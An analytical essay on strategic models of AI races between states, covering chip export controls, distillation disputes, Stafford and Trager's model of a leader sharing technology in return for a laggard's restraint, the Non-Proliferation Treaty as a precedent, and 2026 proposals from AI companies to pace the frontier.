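A close race is less dangerous when luck matters more. If a small lead in performance only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, states have little reason to sacrifice safety for it, even when they know they are level. In that case, openness about capabilities tends to reduce risk, because a state that learns it is far behind can give up.

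Their historical examples fit both accounts loosely. They cite the space race as a close contest in which both sides knew who was ahead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. In the race for long-range missiles, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles to the Soviet Union's four. It looks like a frustrated laggard in this case, although it was not actually behind. Both episodes show governments hurrying, which is only indirect evidence of a higher risk of disaster.

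Which model fits better depends on the technology. A close race is the greater worry if one winner will deploy a system and everyone else will stop. If several states can each field something dangerous, the situation of the state that is behind matters more. Military AI looks more like the second case, since a state can use its cyberweapons or drones even if another state has better ones.

### Chip controls and distillation

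Two disputes between the United States and China in 2026 concern the size of the gap in AI. On 19 November, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide this service have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The US Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop companies from getting round existing chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

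The other dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI, three US security agencies, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but say these companies broke the American companies' terms of use and so developed their own models faster and more cheaply.

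Chip controls tend to widen the gap and distillation tends to narrow it, but under Proposition 2, neither direction is safer in general. If enmity is moderate, a laggard will not gamble, so widening the gap is harmless or helpful and narrowing it may add some risk. If enmity is very high and the laggard remains capable, widening the gap could make it desperate, so letting it catch up would be safer. If the controls leave it incapable, it gives up and the danger falls again.

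It is uncertain whether chip controls can go that far. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that other states will by default stay close behind the United States, because AI companies cannot yet protect their secrets from sophisticated state hackers. He expects these states to be limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI systems. If so, chip controls would slow a laggard's research and also weaken what it can deploy today. In the model, these effects can work against each other, because slower research leaves the laggard in the gap for longer, while weaker deployments make it less likely to gamble.

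*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reaches a similar conclusion about subsidies. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy for one developer's computing power can make the race arbitrarily safe, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety. A moderate subsidy, however, can make the race more dangerous. The parallel is loose because export controls raise one side's costs instead of lowering the other's, but it gives another reason to doubt that increasing one side's advantage always makes the race safer.

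A company that distils an AI model may copy what it can do but learn much less about how it fails. Its country would then be more capable but still a laggard, deploying at the risk δ0. In the two-state model, by contrast, a laggard that catches up with its rival gains both performance and the understanding that makes it safe. In the worked example with enmity at 0.9, raising low-tech performance from 0.112 to 0.13 increases the gap risk from 8.3 to 43.7 per cent, because the laggard starts to gamble.

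Stafford and colleagues foresee a related danger if states can no longer keep secrets from one another. Openness could calm bitter rivals by evening out their capabilities, but it could also turn incapable laggards into capable ones. A leader that expects to lose its advantage this way would have a reason to use it quickly.

Applying the model to these disputes also means treating each side's companies and government as a single player, and assuming that both sides know who is ahead and by how much. The model leaves out other things a desperate laggard might do. Brundage warns that a state might attack if it believed a rival was about to build AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. A wider gap could make such an attack more tempting even if the laggard had nothing worth deploying.

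Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to manipulate the gap between the leader and the laggard. They accept that other countries might make the world safer in some circumstances by helping a laggard catch up or a leader pull further ahead. But they think it may be better to reduce enmity by building institutions that create trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology. They see the result mainly as a way to recognise dangerous moments in a race, when governments should consider every option, including a bargain in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard agrees to stay out of the race.

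## When a leader shares technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager analyse this kind of bargain in "The IAEA Solution", a draft from July 2022. They named the paper after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which spreads civilian nuclear know-how and checks that the countries receiving it are not building weapons. States in the new model can respond to what a rival has done, unlike those in "Safety Not Guaranteed".

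### The game

Two states accumulate discoveries in "basic" AI, each building on the one before. The leader starts at least one discovery ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a separate fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. At the end of the period, the leader may share any discoveries the laggard lacks. Shared discoveries carry no risk of failure, because the leader has already made the mistakes.

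Transformative AI is a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, and it lies somewhere beyond the leader's current knowledge. Nobody knows how far away it is, and each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of reaching it. Once one state reaches it, that state receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss in every later period, and neither makes any further decisions.

Basic discoveries also have value in themselves. If only one state has a discovery, it gets the whole benefit, and if both have it, they split the benefit equally. A leader that shares a discovery therefore gives up half of that benefit.

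### How the bargain enforces itself

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The exception is the discovery that reaches transformative AI, which the leader keeps. If the leader ever fails to share or the laggard does research, the deal ends permanently, after which both usually race.

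The laggard stops its own research in return for the leader's technology. Its knowledge still grows about as fast as it would have through that research, but at no cost, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both states expect half as many failures in each period because only one is doing research.

In return for the technology, the laggard gives up any chance of winning the main race. The bargain does not slow the leader. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader without a competitor would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, but their model does not include this effect.

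### Why the size of the gap matters

One might expect a race to be easiest to avoid when the laggard is far behind. Stafford and Trager prove that this holds if, and only if, each basic discovery is worth no more than a certain amount. Their main numerical example shows why. Research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, each frontier discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI, and a state's research costs each side an average of 0.25 per period in failures. Both states value each period 5 per cent less than the one before. Working through the rules with these settings gives three outcomes for a laggard that is very far behind, depending on how much a discovery is worth per period:

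- **Below about 0.33:** the laggard gives up without a deal, because its own discoveries would not repay the cost of research.
- **Between about 0.33 and 0.5:** the laggard would keep researching, but the leader shares in order to avoid the laggard's accidents.
- **Above 0.5:** the leader would sooner put up with the accidents than give away its discoveries, so both states race.

In the example, winning the race for transformative AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, and losing it brings a loss of 4. A discovery is worth 0.9, so a wide gap leads to a race. The two sides can still make a deal if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader but not so close that it would rather race, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. They find that both sides cooperate at a gap of two discoveries, the laggard defects at a gap of one, and the leader defects at three or more.

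The same calculation shows how much each side gains or loses by keeping the deal instead of racing, measured in periods' worth of research costs:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |

The leader makes its choice just after a discovery. Keeping an older discovery to itself is worth an extra 0.45 per period, or 9 in total once future periods are discounted. It weighs this against the accidents a race could cause and the danger of losing. If it withholds at a gap of two, the gap widens to three and the laggard wins the resulting race 17 per cent of the time. That chance falls to 12 per cent if the leader withholds at a gap of three, which is too low to make sharing worthwhile. Even at a gap of two, the leader gains little from the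 deal compared with the 9 it gives up, so a modest misjudgement could prevent it.

Stafford and Trager then reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, and no deal is possible at any gap. The laggard would now always accept, because defeat is easier to bear, but the leader refuses even at a gap of one, where sharing would leave it 1.2 worse off. Sharing helps protect the leader against defeat, but when defeat is mild, that protection is worth less than what the leader gives up for it.

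Higher stakes therefore widen the range of gaps at which the leader will share. There is always some gap at which the laggard would accept, so the two ranges overlap if the stakes are high enough. The overlap also requires that discoveries are frequent, that each has moderate value, and that any single one is unlikely to be transformative AI. Stafford and Trager derive this result partly by numerical computation.

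In the calculations for "Safety Not Guaranteed", where states could not make deals, lower enmity never raised the minimum risk. When a leader can offer technology in return for restraint, lower enmity makes defeat less painful, which can lead to a race instead of a deal that would have prevented accidents.

### Why not simply pay the laggard?

A single payment would not work, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research. Regular payments can work, sometimes even where sharing technology cannot. But the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap between them grows, the leader has less and less to fear from a race, and the most it is willing to pay falls.

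If the laggard would drop out of the race once it was far enough behind, the leader could eventually stop sharing technology without consequences. The laggard would foresee this and resume research before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop sharing earlier still, and repeating this reasoning leads back to no deal. The problem arises when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, since the laggard can then be fairly sure when the sharing will end. If discoveries are rare, the sharing may last so long that the laggard prefers to keep receiving technology.

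Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking the deal. But if the deal collapses for an unrelated reason, the leader faces a rival as close as ever, whereas payments would have left the rival further behind. The leader may also face the capable laggard that "Safety Not Guaranteed" identifies as a danger.

The bargain also requires the leader to control its knowledge. Stafford and Trager point out that sanctions that limit a technology's spread preserve the value of sharing it. A laggard that can copy the leader's work, for instance through distillation, has less reason to give up anything for it.

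### Cheating in secret

The basic model assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax this in two separate versions.

In one scenario, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It cannot profit from what it learns without revealing it, and a failure would expose the cheating and end the deal. In some settings, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. In others, the laggard stays honest even though nobody can check. This happens when transformative AI is probably far away or when failures are likely or damaging, because a small chance of winning doesn't justify the expense and danger of research. In some cases, the laggard would not cheat even if it had no chance of being caught, because it gets the leader's basic discoveries without doing the research itself.

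In the other version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to hand one over at fixed intervals. The size of its lead now depends partly on luck. A leader with a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period averages two discoveries every five periods, but about 8 per cent of the time it makes none in five. After a long enough run of bad luck, it has no discoveries left to share. The laggard cannot tell this from a breach, so the deal ends. Such a deal can still be an equilibrium if discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable, and if transformative AI is unlikely to be close.

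These are demanding tests, since one side cannot monitor the other at all. But each version hides only one side's actions, and two rivals that both keep secrets well would face both problems at once. Stafford and Trager accept that real agreements will often need some way to detect at least large-scale cheating, which they expect to be visible in hiring and purchases. They also think a little cheating could help, because a laggard that expects to get away with some research may be more willing to sign.

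In the one-shot contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning about a rival can only change how hard a state competes, but in a continuing relationship it also lets the state punish a broken promise. Rivals would first have to agree on what counts as one "discovery". Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader hand over all research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule.

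### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Their historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. President Kennedy had warned in the early 1960s that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow rapidly. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build the bomb. Only five more countries built one after the treaty, and one of them, South Africa, later gave up its weapons. It is debatable how much of this was due to the treaty.

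By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban passing nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be within a decade of being able to build a bomb. The superpowers revised the draft, and Article IV of the final text commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager interpret this as an example of the Goldilocks effect. In their account, the nuclear powers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they were not too close and wanted help with nuclear energy.

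In a 2014 article, Dane Swango denies that the treaty was such a bargain. He argues that Article IV merely continued existing American policy, as Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015) explain in their reviews for *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. States could receive American help without joining the treaty. The offer also appealed mainly to states without nuclear technology, which were not the ones that worried Washington. Gavin adds that the superpowers used other tools too, including threats of sanctions and promises to defend their allies.

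Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to forgo nuclear weapons. They note that Swango himself describes allies and non-aligned countries insisting on something in return. The dissertation *Into the bargain* concludes that the nuclear have-nots managed to write their preferences into the treaty. But the promise was vague. The New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* recounts that negotiators rejected governments' proposals for specific duties to share information and materials.

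In the model's bargain, the laggard loses the leader's help if it breaks the deal. A promise of help can win support for a treaty without working this way. The nuclear case fits the model better after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons's case studies, which the Belfer Center summarises, suggest that this requirement persuaded some states to join.

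Civilian nuclear help can also work against its purpose. Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that states receiving it are more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. One of the studies also found that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader's help cannot be enough for the laggard to build transformative AI, because the leader does not yet know how to build it either. The nuclear leaders, by contrast, had already built the bomb, and civilian nuclear skills are part of what a state needs to build one.

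The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was negotiated after several states had nuclear weapons, whereas Stafford and Trager's model ends once a competitor reaches transformative AI. They treat this difference as a simplification that leaves the main incentives unchanged. In their model, however, the leader has no reason to share technology after reaching transformative AI, since nobody gains by getting there second. The nuclear powers bargained because a second, fifth or tenth nuclear state would matter. The NPT shows that states may trade help for restraint, but it is weak evidence that they would do so before anyone has transformative AI.

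Stafford and Trager draw no firm policy conclusions. They suggest that an international body like the IAEA could arrange such bargains over AI, but that a total ban might be better for the most dangerous research. A deal that slowed down a technology could do more harm than good if that technology would greatly benefit the rest of the world.

### Proposals for restraint among AI companies

The proposals for restraint that AI companies made in late 2026 take a different form. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The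 suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent figures for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure does not cover.

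These proposals concern companies, not states, and they do not trade knowledge for restraint. The two companies' published figures show how far each has progressed, but not how to build a better model. Publishing such figures is closer to monitoring than to sharing technology, and it could help labs notice when a rival breaks a limit. Under a common limit, the leader would also give up some of its advantage, because labs that are behind could catch up until they reached the limit. Stafford and Trager's bargain instead lets the leader stay ahead and continue at full speed.
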